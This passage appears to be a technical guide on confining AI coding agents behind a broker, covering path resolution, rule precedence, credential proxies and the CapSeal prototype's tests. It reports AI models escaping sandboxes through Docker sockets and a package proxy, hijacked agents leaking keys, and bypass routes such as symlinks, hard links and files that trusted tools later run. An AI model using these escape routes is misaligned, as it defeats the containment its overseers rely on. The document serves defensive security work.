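Starting a program is harder to broker, because the supervisor can't call `execve` on another process's behalf. If Alice's own software wants to inspect the program's arguments, Sandlock first freezes every thread and process that could change them. If it can't freeze them all, it refuses the call. But Wang and Zheng don't use the arguments as a security boundary, because an attacker can rename a forbidden program or write another that does the same thing. They leave path rules to Landlock, which decides inside the kernel based on the file actually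 opened.

Ostia's designers arrived at the same remedy two decades earlier, after trying to fix these races in their filtering sandbox. Code to copy arguments safely into the kernel made up about a quarter of that sandbox's kernel module. The sandbox still couldn't prevent races involving symbolic links, and it didn't allow multithreaded programs.

Garfinkel and colleagues' Ostia sends its trusted helper any call that names a file or network address, because the helper must determine what the name refers to. Once the program has an open descriptor, it can read and write directly, which avoids most of the overhead. The helper also handles signals and delivers them only to processes in the same sandbox.

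If a single helper process handled every request in turn, a program waiting for data could block it and prevent another program from sending that data, leaving both waiting forever. Ostia avoids this by using separate helpers. Alice's broker similarly shouldn't let a slow request from session A hold up session B.

Interception slightly delays each operation. In Sandlock, a 256-byte message and its reply took a median of 55 microseconds when the supervisor handled the network calls, compared with 20 without a sandbox. The delay hardly matters next to a model call, which takes at least a tenth of a second, but it could matter to a program that exchanges many small messages.

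For Alice, explicit requests are the better starting point, because her broker offers only a few operations and she wants to understand the ones she approves. She can add interception for programs she can't change, but it shouldn't be the only barrier. Airlock builds on OpenShell, an NVIDIA agent runtime that intercepts the agent's socket calls. OpenShell also blocks every network path except the channel to its supervisor, so if the interception misses a call, the connection fails.

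### Other services that can act for the agent

This confinement is worth little if session A can connect to another privileged service. Docker's background service normally runs as the superuser and can give a container access to any file on the host, so anyone who can send commands to its socket has roughly the superuser's power. Developers sometimes give an agent access to this socket so it can build containers. Session A could then use Docker to read .env or change the broker's policy without sending the broker a request.

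An AI agent with access to Docker's service could bypass the broker even if Docker worked as intended and the broker's checks were perfect. The same problem arises with an SSH agent, a program that holds a user's SSH keys and signs logins on request, or with a desktop service that can start programs under Alice's account. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* reports that in SandboxEscapeBench, a test by the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute, leading models escaped from containers through exposed Docker sockets, writable host directories and excessive privileges.

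Alice's launcher should block every local socket except the broker's, and she can then add exceptions one at a time. Blocking only a list of dangerous sockets isn't enough, because installing a new program may add another. Before allowing a socket, she should consider what the service behind it could do if the agent controlled every message it received. If session A needs to build a container, the broker can offer that one operation with fixed settings while Docker's socket stays blocked.

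### Keeping the broker's own reach small

The broker's socket is also an exception, so the same question applies to it. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their sandbox through the one service they could reach, a package proxy with access to the whole internet. If session A found a flaw in Alice's broker, it could similarly gain whatever access the broker has.

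The broker should therefore have few privileges and limited network access. Its ordinary account already limits its privileges, and it doesn't need Docker's socket. It should be able to reach only the code server, the model provider and any other destination listed in the policy. Landlock can limit the broker to certain ports but not to certain hosts, so Alice also needs a firewall rule that restricts which addresses UID 990 can contact.

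GitLab also recommends blocking proxy functions that ordinary clients never use, such as administration. On Alice's machine, the agents' socket should accept only the operations agents need. Changing the policy, enrolling a session and answering an approval prompt belong on a separate socket that only Alice and her launcher can reach. Otherwise, one mistake in the broker's access checks could let session A approve its own request.

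## Checking a request and carrying it out

Session A now has only one way to affect anything outside its own process, which is to ask the broker. How much harm it can do depends on which operations the broker offers and how carefully it performs them. Alice's broker offers five:

| Operation | What session A chooses | What the broker fixes |
|---|---|---|
| read | A path | The workspace |
| write | A path and the new contents | The workspace |
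| run | A program from a short list, and its arguments | The program file, its environment and its sandbox |
| restart_database | Nothing | The service and the command that restarts it |
| push_branch | A branch name | The repository, the server and the deploy key |

Session A supplies no arguments to `restart_database` and the broker always does the same thing, so the broker doesn't have to predict the effect of the request. If Alice had instead built a single "run this command" operation, which any coding agent can already use, the broker would have to predict the effect of every command before allowing it.

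Grida's *Execution authority*, a design document for software that hosts agents, calls the narrow kind of operation a structured capability and the general kind raw execution. An operation's category depends on who chooses its important inputs, not its name. A `fetch` operation is narrow if the host fixes the address or checks the model's URL and every redirect against a list. If the model can supply any URL, Grida treats the operation as raw execution and confines it as it would a shell.

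The broker still needs to check the arguments of narrow operations. For example, git treats a leading hyphen in a branch name as the start of an option, and a colon as the separator between the source and destination of a push. The broker should accept only names that fit a strict pattern and build the rest of the command itself. It should also pass the arguments to git as a list, so that no shell interprets them.

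### Why a list of allowed commands isn't enough

Many agents let the model write commands, then compare the text of each command with a list of rules. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments are fragile. For example, a pattern that limits the download program curl to GitHub misses the same request if an option comes before the address, if the address starts with https instead of http, or if the address is stored in a variable. Alice gets an extra prompt when an allow rule misses a command it should match, but a deny rule that fails this way may let the command run.

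Options can also change what a permitted command does. One option makes `git diff` write its output to a file, and another, placed before the subcommand, can make git run a program of the caller's choice. A developer may well list `git diff` as safe anyway, because it normally only reads. Commey cites a published flaw in which an allowed git command could overwrite the repository's configuration, and the new configuration took effect the next time the developer used git.

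ZTAC therefore requires the git subcommand to come first, and refuses 14 options that write files, run programs or select another repository. It also refuses their shortened forms, because git accepts any unambiguous abbreviation of a long option. Checking arguments doesn't work for Python, since a script can do anything the interpreter can, whatever its arguments are.

Codex matches commands more carefully. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, it compares lists of arguments, and it splits a simple shell script into separate commands and checks each one. If a script contains variables, redirection or anything else that Codex can't safely split, it treats the whole script as one command. A forbidden command therefore isn't allowed just because it follows an allowed one. But this matching doesn't show what an allowed program will do with its options, and a command that the rules allow runs outside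 Codex's sandbox.

### Resolving config.txt before deciding

Commey built ZTAC around one rule, which is that the broker decides on the object an operation will use and then uses only that object. Session A's request to read config.txt would go through these steps:

1. The broker looks up session A's workspace in its own record of the connection. The request can't name a different workspace.
2. It resolves config.txt as the kernel would, follows the link, and arrives at .env. If the result were outside the workspace, it would refuse.
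3. It records the device and inode number of .env. An inode number identifies a file within a file system, whatever the file's name. Suppose it is 524311.
4. It matches .env against the policy, which requires approval, and Alice sees a request to read .env.
5. If she agrees, the broker starts from the workspace directory and opens the resolved path one component at a time, without following links. Here there is only one component, but settings/dev/.env would have three.
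6. It checks that the file it opened is still inode 524311 on the same device, and returns the contents.

Steps 5 and 6 protect against changes made after the check:

| What has changed since the check | What happens |
|---|---|
| config.txt links to another file | Nothing, because the broker opens .env and doesn't use config.txt again |
| .env, or a directory leading to it, has become a link | The open fails |
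| .env is a different ordinary file | The inode numbers differ, so the broker refuses |
| .env is the same file with new contents | The broker returns the new contents |

A file system can give a deleted file's inode number to a new file. If the broker has to wait for Alice between the check and the read, it should keep the checked file open so that the file system can't reuse the number.

Claude Code checks both the requested path and the file it leads to. According to Anthropic, an allow rule applies only if both match, and a deny rule applies if either does. When a tool then opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location.

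### The same steps with openat2

On Linux, one system call can replace the walk through the directories. `openat2`, introduced in Linux 5.6, opens a path relative to a directory descriptor and lets the caller restrict how the kernel resolves it. The C library has no function for it, so the broker uses `syscall`:

```c
struct open_how how = {
    .flags   = O_RDONLY | O_NONBLOCK | O_CLOEXEC,
    .resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS
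             | RESOLVE_NO_XDEV,
};

int fd = syscall(SYS_openat2, workspace, ".env", &how, sizeof how);

struct stat now;
if (fd == -1 || fstat(fd, &now) == -1
        || !S_ISREG(now.st_mode)
        || now.st_dev != checked.st_dev
        || now.st_ino != checked.st_ino)
    return REFUSE;
```

`workspace` is a descriptor for session A's directory, and `checked` holds the values from step 3. `O_NONBLOCK` stops the broker from waiting forever if someone has put a named pipe at that path, and the broker then uses `S_ISREG` to reject anything but a regular file.

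The older flag O_NOFOLLOW covers only the last component of a path, so it doesn't protect against an earlier directory that has become a link. According to Linux man-pages' *openat2(2)*, RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS covers every component. RESOLVE_BENEATH blocks any path that leaves the starting directory, and RESOLVE_NO_XDEV blocks any path that crosses into another mounted file system. The broker can identify the problem from the error code, which is ELOOP for a link and EXDEV for a path that left the directory or crossed into another mount.

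A similar flag, RESOLVE_IN_ROOT, treats the workspace as the root of the file system, so a request for /etc/passwd would resolve to etc/passwd inside the workspace. A broker should refuse and record such a request, and RESOLVE_BENEATH makes that easier.

None of these flags replaces the policy check. With RESOLVE_BENEATH alone, `openat2` would follow the link from config.txt to .env and open the secrets file, because both files are inside the workspace.

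### Writes, hard links and letter case

When a write creates a new file, there is no inode number to check. ZTAC resolves the part of the path that already exists and appends the rest as written, but refuses `..` in the new part. It creates a temporary file in the directory it has reached and renames that file over the target. If the target's name is a link, the rename replaces the link and doesn't touch the file it pointed to. Commey cites a published flaw in six coding assistants, which wrote through a link in the project to a file in the user's home directory while their approval prompts showed only the link's name.

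ZTAC checks the old file and renames the new one in separate system calls, so another process could change the target in between. It prevents this among its own sessions by handling one request at a time and leaving no agent-started program running between requests. But Alice's editor could still save the file between the two calls. Anson Biggs' *Agent Permission Gates Research* (2026), a comparison of the permission checks in five coding agents, recommends tying each write to the version of the file it is meant to replace. The broker can then refuse the write if Alice has edited the file since the agent read it.

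Brightwave's broker is stricter. When a user has only picked a folder, the agent can create files there but not overwrite existing ones, so the worst outcome is an unwanted new file. That suits an agent that delivers reports, but not a coding agent, which has to edit existing source files.

A hard link is a second name for the same file. Unlike a symbolic link, it doesn't store a path to another file that the broker could follow. If notes.txt and .env are hard links to one file, resolving notes.txt gives notes.txt, and a rule about .env doesn't apply. The file system counts each file's names, and ZTAC requires approval to read any file with more than one, because the broker has no record of the other names.

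The default macOS file system ignores letter case, so a request for .ENV opens .env. Resolving an existing path returns the stored spelling, but a new file keeps the spelling the agent chose. ZTAC therefore ignores case when it matches rules. Alice should do the same on Linux, where .ENV and .env are normally different files, because a colleague may check out the repository on a Mac.

### Network destinations

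ZTAC parses a URL once, uses the scheme, host and port to decide whether to allow the request, and sends the request to that parsed address. This prevents a second parser from interpreting the URL differently and changing the destination. Permission for one port doesn't cover services on other ports of the same host. ZTAC follows a redirect only to a destination that the session could have contacted without approval.

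Commey notes that ZTAC matches hosts by name, so it would still allow a request to an approved name that resolves to a machine on the internal network. Grida's design prevents this by checking the resolved address and keeping it for the whole connection. This isn't possible if an external proxy looks up the name, so a host that needs the check has to reject connections through that proxy.

### Allow, ask or deny

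After resolving the request, the broker compares it with Alice's rules, each of which allows, denies or asks her. These are some of the rules for session A, where `**` matches any path:

```
read               **           allow
read               **/.env*     ask
write              **           allow
write              .git/**      deny
restart_database                allow
push_branch        feature/**   ask
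```

Two rules match a request to read .env, so the result depends on how the broker chooses between them. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask, then allow, and OpenAI ranks Codex's rules in the same order of strictness. Docker's agent software checks allow before ask, according to Docker's *Permissions*. ZTAC uses the first rule that matches, while OpenCode, according to Anson Biggs, uses the last.

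| Which rule wins | Result for .env | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The strictest (Claude Code, Codex) | Ask | A narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad ask or deny rule |
| Deny, then allow, then ask (Docker) | Allow | An ask rule does nothing where an allow rule also matches |
| The first in the file (ZTAC) | Allow | Exceptions have to come before the general rule |
| The last in the file (OpenCode) | Ask | A later, broad allow rule can override an earlier deny rule |

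Alice should let the strictest rule win. If she misjudges how two rules interact, the result is usually an extra prompt or a refusal, which is better than an exposed file. But she can't allow .env.example, a template that normally contains no secrets, while the pattern `**/.env*` requires approval. She would have to list the protected names more precisely. In ZTAC, an allow rule for .env.example placed before the pattern would be enough.

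The broker should refuse a request that matches no rule. ZTAC does this for network destinations but allows access to workspace files unless one of its 26 default rules restricts it. Allowing file access by default is less safe, but nobody can list in advance the names of all the files a coding agent will create. ZTAC also lets a session read back a file it wrote through the broker, such as a test certificate, without the approval it would otherwise need, as long as the file's hash hasn't changed.

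Other defaults in the rules also need care. In Codex's format, a rule with no stated decision allows the command, but a broker meant to contain hostile agents should refuse to load such a rule. One Codex feature worth copying is that each rule can include examples of commands it should and shouldn't match, which Codex checks when it loads the file. Anthropic warns that in its agent software, a list of allowed tools doesn't limit the mode that bypasses permission checks, so that mode also approves tools that aren't on the list.

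When a request needs the user's approval and no user is available, the broker should deny it. Claude Code has a mode that does this, and Anson Biggs found that Gemini CLI denies by default when it runs without a user. Hermes, another agent in the comparison, approved requests automatically in some of these cases.

### Judging a request by the caller's permissions

The broker's account, UID 990, can open files in both workspaces, restart the database and use the deploy key. If the broker tried each operation and relied on the kernel to refuse the forbidden ones, session A could read session B's files, and session B could restart the database. The broker would then be a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler.

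Alice's broker therefore keeps a set of rules for each session and identifies the session from the connection. As a second safeguard, it can open each session's workspace directory when the session starts and resolve all of that session's paths from the resulting descriptor. With RESOLVE_BENEATH, a path from session A can't reach session B's workspace, even if one of Alice's rules is wrong. The descriptor works much like one of Hardy's capabilities.

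If the broker offered a copy operation, it would have to check that session A may read the source and write to the destination. Brightwave keeps importing and writing separate so that an agent can't combine them to move data between folders.

The broker also needs to control where a push goes. It should take the server's address from Alice's policy, because an attacker may have written the repository's configuration, which defines the server that "origin" refers to. Otherwise, session A could get the deploy key used at a destination Alice never chose.

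### Returning the contents or an open descriptor

After the broker opens a file for session A, it can either send back the contents or, as Ostia does, pass the open descriptor over the socket. According to the Linux man-pages, a receiver of the descriptor gets a reference to the same open file.

The broker can't readily take back a file descriptor once it has passed it to a session. Suppose Alice approves one read of .env at noon, and the broker passes session A a descriptor for the file. At three o'clock she adds a production password to .env. If her editor changes the existing file, session A can read the password without sending another request. Many editors instead save by replacing the file, in which case session A's descriptor still refers to the old one. Closing the broker's own copy of the descriptor doesn't cut off session A's access, and neither does changing the file's permissions,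 because the kernel checked those when the broker opened the file.

If the broker returns the contents, session A gets only the version that Alice approved, and the broker can limit the size and record a hash of what it sent. But copying a large file takes longer, and an ordinary program needs changes to receive its input this way. In Grida's design, a structured capability never gives the model the underlying file descriptor.

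Returning the file's contents is the better default for Alice. If a program needs a descriptor, the broker can copy the contents into an anonymous file in memory, seal it against changes, and pass a descriptor for the copy. The broker should never pass a directory descriptor, because session A might be able to use it to open other files.

### Programs that the broker starts

Session A also needs to run git and its tests, but the broker's file checks don't cover what a program does after it starts. Anthropic notes that Claude Code's rules for reading files likewise don't apply to a Python script that opens a file itself.

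On Alice's machine, a program that the broker starts would normally run under UID 990 and could read the deploy key. The broker should therefore have a launcher start it under another account, and confine it as well. ZTAC prepares each program in several ways:

- The request contains a name such as "git", which the broker maps to a program file it chose at startup. A file called git in the workspace can't take its place.
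- The broker clears the environment, because variables can change which libraries, settings and helper programs a program uses. It then sets the home directory to the workspace and provides a private temporary directory.
- It generates a sandbox profile for the program from the same rules that it applies to direct requests.

The program also mustn't inherit the broker's open files. The broker should set the close-on-exec flag in the same call that opens each file. As Ubuntu's manual page for `open` explains, if the broker sets the flag afterwards, another thread may start a program before the flag is set, and that program inherits the descriptor.

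Commey's profile denies everything by default. It allows the program only to read system libraries, its own tools and the workspace, write to the workspace and the temporary directory, and execute its own tools. The program can't use the network, start other processes or connect to the broker's socket. With access to the socket, a test script might try to send its own requests.

The broker has to adapt the path rules for macOS. ZTAC uses the first matching rule and Seatbelt uses the last, so the broker writes the rules into the profile in reverse order. A running program can't wait for Alice's approval, so "ask" becomes "deny". Where a rule restricts reading a file, the profile also prevents the program from renaming it or creating a hard link to it. Seatbelt can't detect a hard link that already exists, so ZTAC refuses to start a program if any ordinary file in the workspace has more than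 one name. This also blocks harmless repositories, because git can create hard links when it clones from a local path.

Git needs extra restrictions. ZTAC fixes the repository's location and overrides 14 settings, which turns off hooks, credential helpers and other ways for git to start programs. A repository can also define commands with arbitrary names, which no fixed list of settings can fully turn off, but the sandbox stops git from running them. The option checks are still necessary because the sandbox has to let git write to its own configuration. Since ZTAC's git can't use the network, Alice's broker would need an exception for pushes to her code server.

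Many build tools start other processes, so they fail in this sandbox. Commey suggests that on Linux, a control group could guarantee that every process a program starts is ended when the request ends. A process group can't guarantee this, because a child process can leave it.

Protecting .env is harder in the Linux version, because Landlock can't exclude the file after giving a program access to the workspace. Commey suggests either showing the program a view of the workspace without the protected files or using a supervisor like Sandlock's, but he hasn't built either. Alice's broker could create such a view with a mount namespace in which an empty file covers .env. If it can't set up the sandbox, it should refuse to run the program, as Brightwave's broker does.

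### Flaws in ZTAC's own checks

Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC while writing its tests and reviewing its code, and fixed all of them. Two involved approvals. The other six were in its handling of paths and programs:

| Type of flaw | What was wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Check-to-use race | The broker refused links only in the last component of a path, so a directory could become a link after the check | Open every component without following links, and leave no started program running |
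| Renamed directory | A rule protected the files in a directory, but a program could fill another directory and give it the protected name | Protect the names of directories that appear in restricting rules |
| Letter case | The broker matched the names of new files by exact spelling | Ignore case in the broker and the sandbox |
| File name treated as code | The broker put file names into the sandbox profile unescaped, so a name could add permissions | Escape every path, and refuse control characters in requests |
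| Inconsistent checks | Direct reads of hard-linked files needed approval, but a program could read them without it | Start no program while such a file exists |
| Faulty setting | The broker tried to turn off external diff programs with an empty setting, which broke `git diff` | Use git's own option for turning them off |

The unescaped file names were especially dangerous because they let the agent widen the sandbox meant to contain it. snapd had a similar flaw in how it handled its callers' addresses. When a broker generates a profile or a command, it must treat every name the agent supplies as data.

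The faulty git setting exposed nothing, but the tests missed it because they ran only the summary form of `git diff`. Commey doesn't claim to have found every flaw, and writes that extending the tests kept revealing new ways to name a protected file.

### Files that other tools run later

Session A can also write a file that does nothing until another program runs it. Some editors run tasks when a user opens a folder, coding agents run hooks from a project's settings, and git applies the configuration of any directory it accepts as a repository. When Alice uses these tools, they run under her account, outside the agent's sandbox. Commey cites seven published sandbox escapes, most of which left the sandbox intact and relied on a file that a trusted tool ran later.

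ZTAC requires approval before an agent writes shell scripts, automated build settings, or settings for editors and other agents. It denies all direct writes to .git. But Git accepts a directory under any name as a repository if it contains a file called HEAD and two directories, and editors recognise a Python environment by the files inside it. ZTAC's rules therefore protect HEAD, the environment's configuration file and its Python interpreter wherever they appear.

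These rules cover only the cases someone already knows about. If Alice installs an editor extension that runs a file with some other name, her broker will let session A write that file until she adds a rule. The broker can't detect this because the file's effect depends on tools the broker doesn't control.

Rules can't solve the problem for ordinary project files either. Session A's work includes editing the tests and the Makefile, which contains build commands, and Alice will run both. If she required approval for every such edit, she would be approving much of the agent's normal work. She should review the changes before building the project, or build it in a container that has no access to her keys.

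## Using passwords and keys the agent never sees

Session A has finished work on the branch feature/typo and needs to push it. The code server accepts only pushes made with the deploy key. Alice could copy the key into session A's workspace. Many agents get their credentials this way, from a file or an environment variable.

An agent that holds a key for pushing a branch can also disclose that key. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) point out in *CapSeal* that an agent under an attacker's influence can put a key into a log or a tool's parameters. The agent can also paraphrase or transform the key first, so a filter that searches outgoing text for the key may miss it.

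Disclosure is worse than misuse because an attacker who has the key no longer needs session A. They can push from their own computer after the session has ended, and the broker can't refuse or record the push. Alice would have little time to replace the key. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) reports that Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis published 300 software images containing decoy keys. In the first round of 100 images, bots used the Amazon cloud keys after a median of 51 seconds, and the fastest took 7.86 seconds. A hijacked agent could send the key straight to its attacker, who wouldn't have to search public registries as those bots did.

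A sandbox doesn't protect a key from someone who has access to the sandbox itself. Daytona's *Security Advisory* (2026) reports that its service passed the user's API credential into a process in the sandbox. The standard sandbox also gave superuser rights without a password, so anyone with a shell there could read the credential from memory and impersonate the user.

If the broker keeps the key and adds it to the agent's requests, the agent can't disclose the key but can still use it for anything the broker allows. For example, an agent that can push to a repository's main branch can put malicious code there without having a copy of the key. How much misuse remains possible depends on how much of the push the agent carries out itself.

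### Forwarding an SSH agent

Alice's SSH agent, the program that signs logins with her keys, isn't an AI agent. Her launcher could forward it by making its socket available to session A. The push would then work like this:

1. Session A runs git, which starts the SSH client and connects to the code server.
2. The client prepares a login message that identifies this connection and sends it to the SSH agent.
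3. The SSH agent signs the message with the deploy key and returns the signature.
4. The code server checks the signature, and session A sends the branch.

Docker Sandboxes, which runs coding agents in small virtual machines, can forward the user's SSH agent to the sandbox. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, processes in the sandbox can request signatures but can't read or copy a private key.

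The SSH agent can't restrict the push because the login message doesn't include the branch name or any other details of what session A will do after logging in. Session A could overwrite main or delete branches if the code server allows it. If the SSH agent also holds Alice's personal key, session A could log in to other servers that accept that key. Docker's network rules limit which servers the sandbox can reach, but not what it does there.

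Some signatures also stay valid after the session ends. Docker supports signing commits with the forwarded SSH agent, so a hijacked session could sign a malicious commit in Alice's name.

### Inserting the credential with a proxy

Git can also push over HTTPS, using an access token instead of an SSH key. In Docker Sandboxes, a proxy on the host can supply the token:

1. Session A's git sends its request without the real token. Where a program insists on having one, the sandbox contains a placeholder such as "proxy-managed".
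2. The proxy intercepts the request and matches its destination to a service, such as GitHub.
3. It looks up the token on the host and overwrites the request's authentication header.
4. It forwards the request over HTTPS and passes back the response.

Docker's proxy adds the GitHub token to requests for six hosts, including the main site and the API. Session A could therefore push to every repository the token covers and do anything else the token permits through the API. A token with narrow permissions reduces the damage. It may also be less attractive to thieves, since the bots in the decoy experiment didn't run up charges on any of the AI keys with restricted permissions.

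The proxy also has to keep the token out of the response, because some services repeat a request's headers in error messages. For user-defined secrets, Docker's proxy masks the value in responses, including its percent-encoded and base64 forms. Docker warns that masking can't catch every transformation, such as a secret split across separate fields, and that the proxy doesn't inspect WebSocket messages.

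Where the proxy inserts the secret also matters. According to the August 2026 version of Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy at that time replaced a user-defined secret's placeholder anywhere in a request. It now replaces the placeholder only in chosen headers. This is safer because a service may store a request's body and display it later, for example as a comment that session A can read.

stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* lists two flaws in this proxy from October 2026. In CVE-2026-105452, the proxy could forward a credential supplied by the sandbox alongside the one it inserted. Some services might then log the request in to an attacker's account and expose the data it contained. In CVE-2026-105570, the proxy treated upper and lower case in host names as different when it decided whether to mask a login response, so real tokens could reach the sandbox.

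A proxy should therefore remove every credential the caller supplies before it adds its own. NVIDIA says its proxy for model requests does this. A proxy should also convert each host name to one standard form and use that form for every decision.

### Performing the whole push

Alice's broker takes only a branch name from session A and performs the push itself, so session A can't push to main, delete a branch or request a signature.

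The agent can still push harmful code to any branch under feature/, and replace earlier commits there if the broker permits forced pushes. If the code server builds each new branch automatically, the pushed code may also run there with whatever access the build has.

The git process that the broker starts shouldn't be able to read the key either, because a repository's configuration can make git run other programs. The broker can start a private SSH agent that holds only the deploy key, and give this git process access to the agent's socket for the length of the push. A program that got around the restrictions on git could then request a signature but couldn't copy the key.

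| Arrangement | Can session A disclose the key? | Misuse that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the workspace | Yes | Anything the key permits, from anywhere, until Alice revokes it |
| Forwarded SSH agent | No | Logins and signatures with every key the SSH agent holds |
| Proxy that inserts a token | Only if a response reveals it | Any request to an approved host that the token permits |
| Broker that performs the push | Only if the broker's reply reveals it | Harmful commits on permitted branches |

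Performing the whole operation leaves the least room for misuse, but Alice has to write code for each operation, and an ordinary `git push` inside session A's sandbox fails. The extra work is worthwhile for a key that can change a shared repository. The proxy suits a service with many kinds of request, provided the token itself has narrow permissions.

### CapSeal's six stages

CapSeal is a prototype broker that keeps secrets away from agents. An agent reaches it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools, and an adapter forwards the requests over a Unix domain socket. The prototype performs HTTP requests and SSH commands, so Alice would have to add an operation for pushing branches. Session A's push would then go through these stages:

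1. **Registration.** Session A connects, and the broker reads its peer credentials and ties a new session record to that connection.
2. **Capability request.** Session A states what it wants to do, which secret the operation needs, and a scope, such as one server and one repository. It gives the secret's name, since it doesn't have the value.
3. **Policy evaluation.** The broker grants the request, denies it or requires further approval. If it consults an external policy service and gets no answer in time, it denies the request. If it grants the request, it returns a handle, which is a reference to this limited permission.
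4. **Invocation.** Session A sends the handle with the branch name, a sequence number, a nonce and a timestamp.
5. **Execution.** The broker checks the message against the session, the handle and the scope, then uses the key to push the branch. It removes secrets from the output before returning it.
6. **Logging.** The broker adds the event to a log designed to reveal later changes.

With illustrative field names, the message in the fourth stage might look like this:

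```json
{
  "session_id": "sess_a",
  "handle": "cap_push_1",
  "payload": {"branch": "feature/typo"},
  "sequence": 7,
  "nonce": "c41f7e0b9a6d4825",
  "timestamp_ms": 1791374400000
}
```

The sequence number must increase with every message, so the broker refuses a second copy of message 7. The timestamp stops an attacker from holding back message 7 and delivering it an hour later, if its number is still unused. The nonce adds little as long as the broker remembers the last sequence number.

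The handle resembles one of Hardy's capabilities, but possessing it isn't enough, since the broker accepts it only in the session and on the connection it was issued for. If session B reads session A's handle in a log file, it can't use the handle to push. The handle also expires, has a limited number of uses, and stops working as soon as the broker revokes it.

### What a CapSeal handle can limit

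| Part of the request | HTTP | SSH |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Method, host and path | Host, user and the server's own key |
| Content | Size and structure of the body; permitted headers | Start of the command and number of arguments |
| Other limits | No authorization header from the caller | No SSH agent forwarding; maximum output size |

For HTTP, the broker checks the request's body against a schema, which describes the fields it may contain and their types. One of the paper's examples permits only POST requests to a model provider's chat endpoint, with a body in the form of a chat request. The schema would stop session A from adding an unexpected field, but a valid chat request can still contain any text. A push request with the right structure could likewise contain a harmful commit.

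For SSH, the broker compares the key the server presents with one recorded in the handle. If an attacker redirects the connection to another machine, the host name may still match but the key won't. Jin and colleagues also considered letting the broker sign for the agent, as a forwarded SSH agent does, but decided against it because its safety would depend on forwarding restrictions that are difficult to enforce.

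The paper's SSH example would be too loose for Alice. It identifies the server's key only as "ssh-ed25519", a key type that many servers use, so she would need to record the full key or its fingerprint. It also allows any command that starts with `ssh -i` and has at most three arguments, which doesn't appear to restrict what runs on the server, so a fixed command would be safer.

CapSeal's agent also proposes the scope in its request. A hijacked session A could ask for every branch in every repository, and the handle would enforce that scope if the policy granted it. Alice's policy therefore has to set the maximum scope for each session.

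### What CapSeal's tests show

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baselines that gave the agent the secret directly. For both HTTP and SSH, they ran a legitimate task, a prompt designed to make the agent reveal the secret, and one designed to make it use the secret outside its permitted scope.

| Test | Both baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP key leaked | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| SSH key leaked | 0.000 | 0.000 |
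| Unauthorized use, HTTP | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorized use, SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Legitimate task completed, HTTP and SSH | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only the first row shows an improvement. The baselines disclosed the HTTP key in every trial, while CapSeal never disclosed it. This was largely expected, since an agent that never receives a key can't repeat it, but it confirms that the broker's responses didn't leak the key back to the agent in these trials.

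The SSH leakage and unauthorized-use tests provide no evidence that CapSeal helps, because the attacks also failed against the baselines. The limits on host, path and command may work, but these trials did not test them. A useful trial would need an attack that succeeds when the agent has the key and there is no broker. For Alice, unauthorized use matters more than leakage, because session A is still able to do it.

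The zero rates of unauthorized use also come from a limited number of trials. The paper's 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.037 corresponds to about 100 trials in each case (3.84 ÷ (100 + 3.84) ≈ 0.037), so an attack that succeeded 1% of the time could easily have gone unseen.

The broker added little delay. Over 500 measured requests for each protocol, the median rose as follows:

| Protocol | Direct | CapSeal | Added |
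|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP | 0.160 ms | 0.309 ms | 0.149 ms |
| SSH | 7.470 ms | 7.678 ms | 0.208 ms |

The servers were local, no language model ran during the measurements, and the SSH figures leave out the time to set up and authenticate a connection. The measurements are therefore good estimates of how long the broker's own work takes, but not of how long a push would take. CapSeal was also faster than two other defences, CaMeL and ClawKeeper. That comparison is weaker because Jin and colleagues used simplified versions of those defences that they had rebuilt themselves.

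### Keeping a credential bound to its destination

A flaw in Docker Sandboxes shows how a key can leak even when the agent never sees it. Docker Sandboxes sets up agents from packages called kits, each of which lists the services it needs and the domains that should receive each credential. When a developer first runs a third-party kit, the software prompts them to approve these domains and records the answer.

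A kit can change after that. According to Docker, a kit loaded from a Git repository follows the default branch unless the user specifies a revision. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) explains that the software didn't check the destinations again on later runs, a flaw listed as CVE-2026-136998. A malicious update could replace the approved domain with an attacker's server, and the proxy would then send the real API key there without prompting the developer. The log didn't show that the proxy had added a key, so the request looked ordinary.

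The agent's virtual machine worked as intended. The proxy was a confused deputy, because it had the authority to send the key but took the destination from a kit that somebody else could edit.

The flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. PCQuest reports that Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found it and demonstrated it with a test Anthropic credential, and that the findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. Version 0.43.0 introduced the flaw, and Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026.

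Docker had already promised the right behavior in its August documentation, which said users would see a new prompt whenever a kit requested domains that the existing approval didn't cover. Notes for a pre-release of version 0.33.0, reproduced in NewReleases' *github docker/sbx-releases v0.33.0-rc3*, also describe dropping credentials for unapproved destinations when a sandbox starts, at least with a strict setting turned on. The current documentation lists approved domains separately for API keys and for OAuth, a method of signing in without giving a program the password. If both lists are empty, the software treats the approval as missing.

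An approval to use a key should therefore include the destination, and the broker should compare the two every time, immediately before it uses the key. Alice's record for session A might contain:

```
session       A
operation     push_branch
secret        deploy key
server        git.example.com, port 22
server key    (full fingerprint)
repository    alice/app
```

If any of these values doesn't match the push the broker is about to perform, the broker should refuse and ask Alice for a new approval. A broker that sends a token over HTTPS also shouldn't follow a redirect with the token attached unless Alice has approved the new destination. She will have to approve the push again when her company moves the repository or replaces the server's key, but this should be rare enough for her to check the new values properly.

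## Asking a person and keeping a record

When session A asks to read config.txt, the broker can determine that the request leads to .env, but not whether Alice wants the agent to have those passwords for this task, so her policy holds the request until she answers. The rule should allow operations she would always approve and deny those she would always refuse, without asking her.

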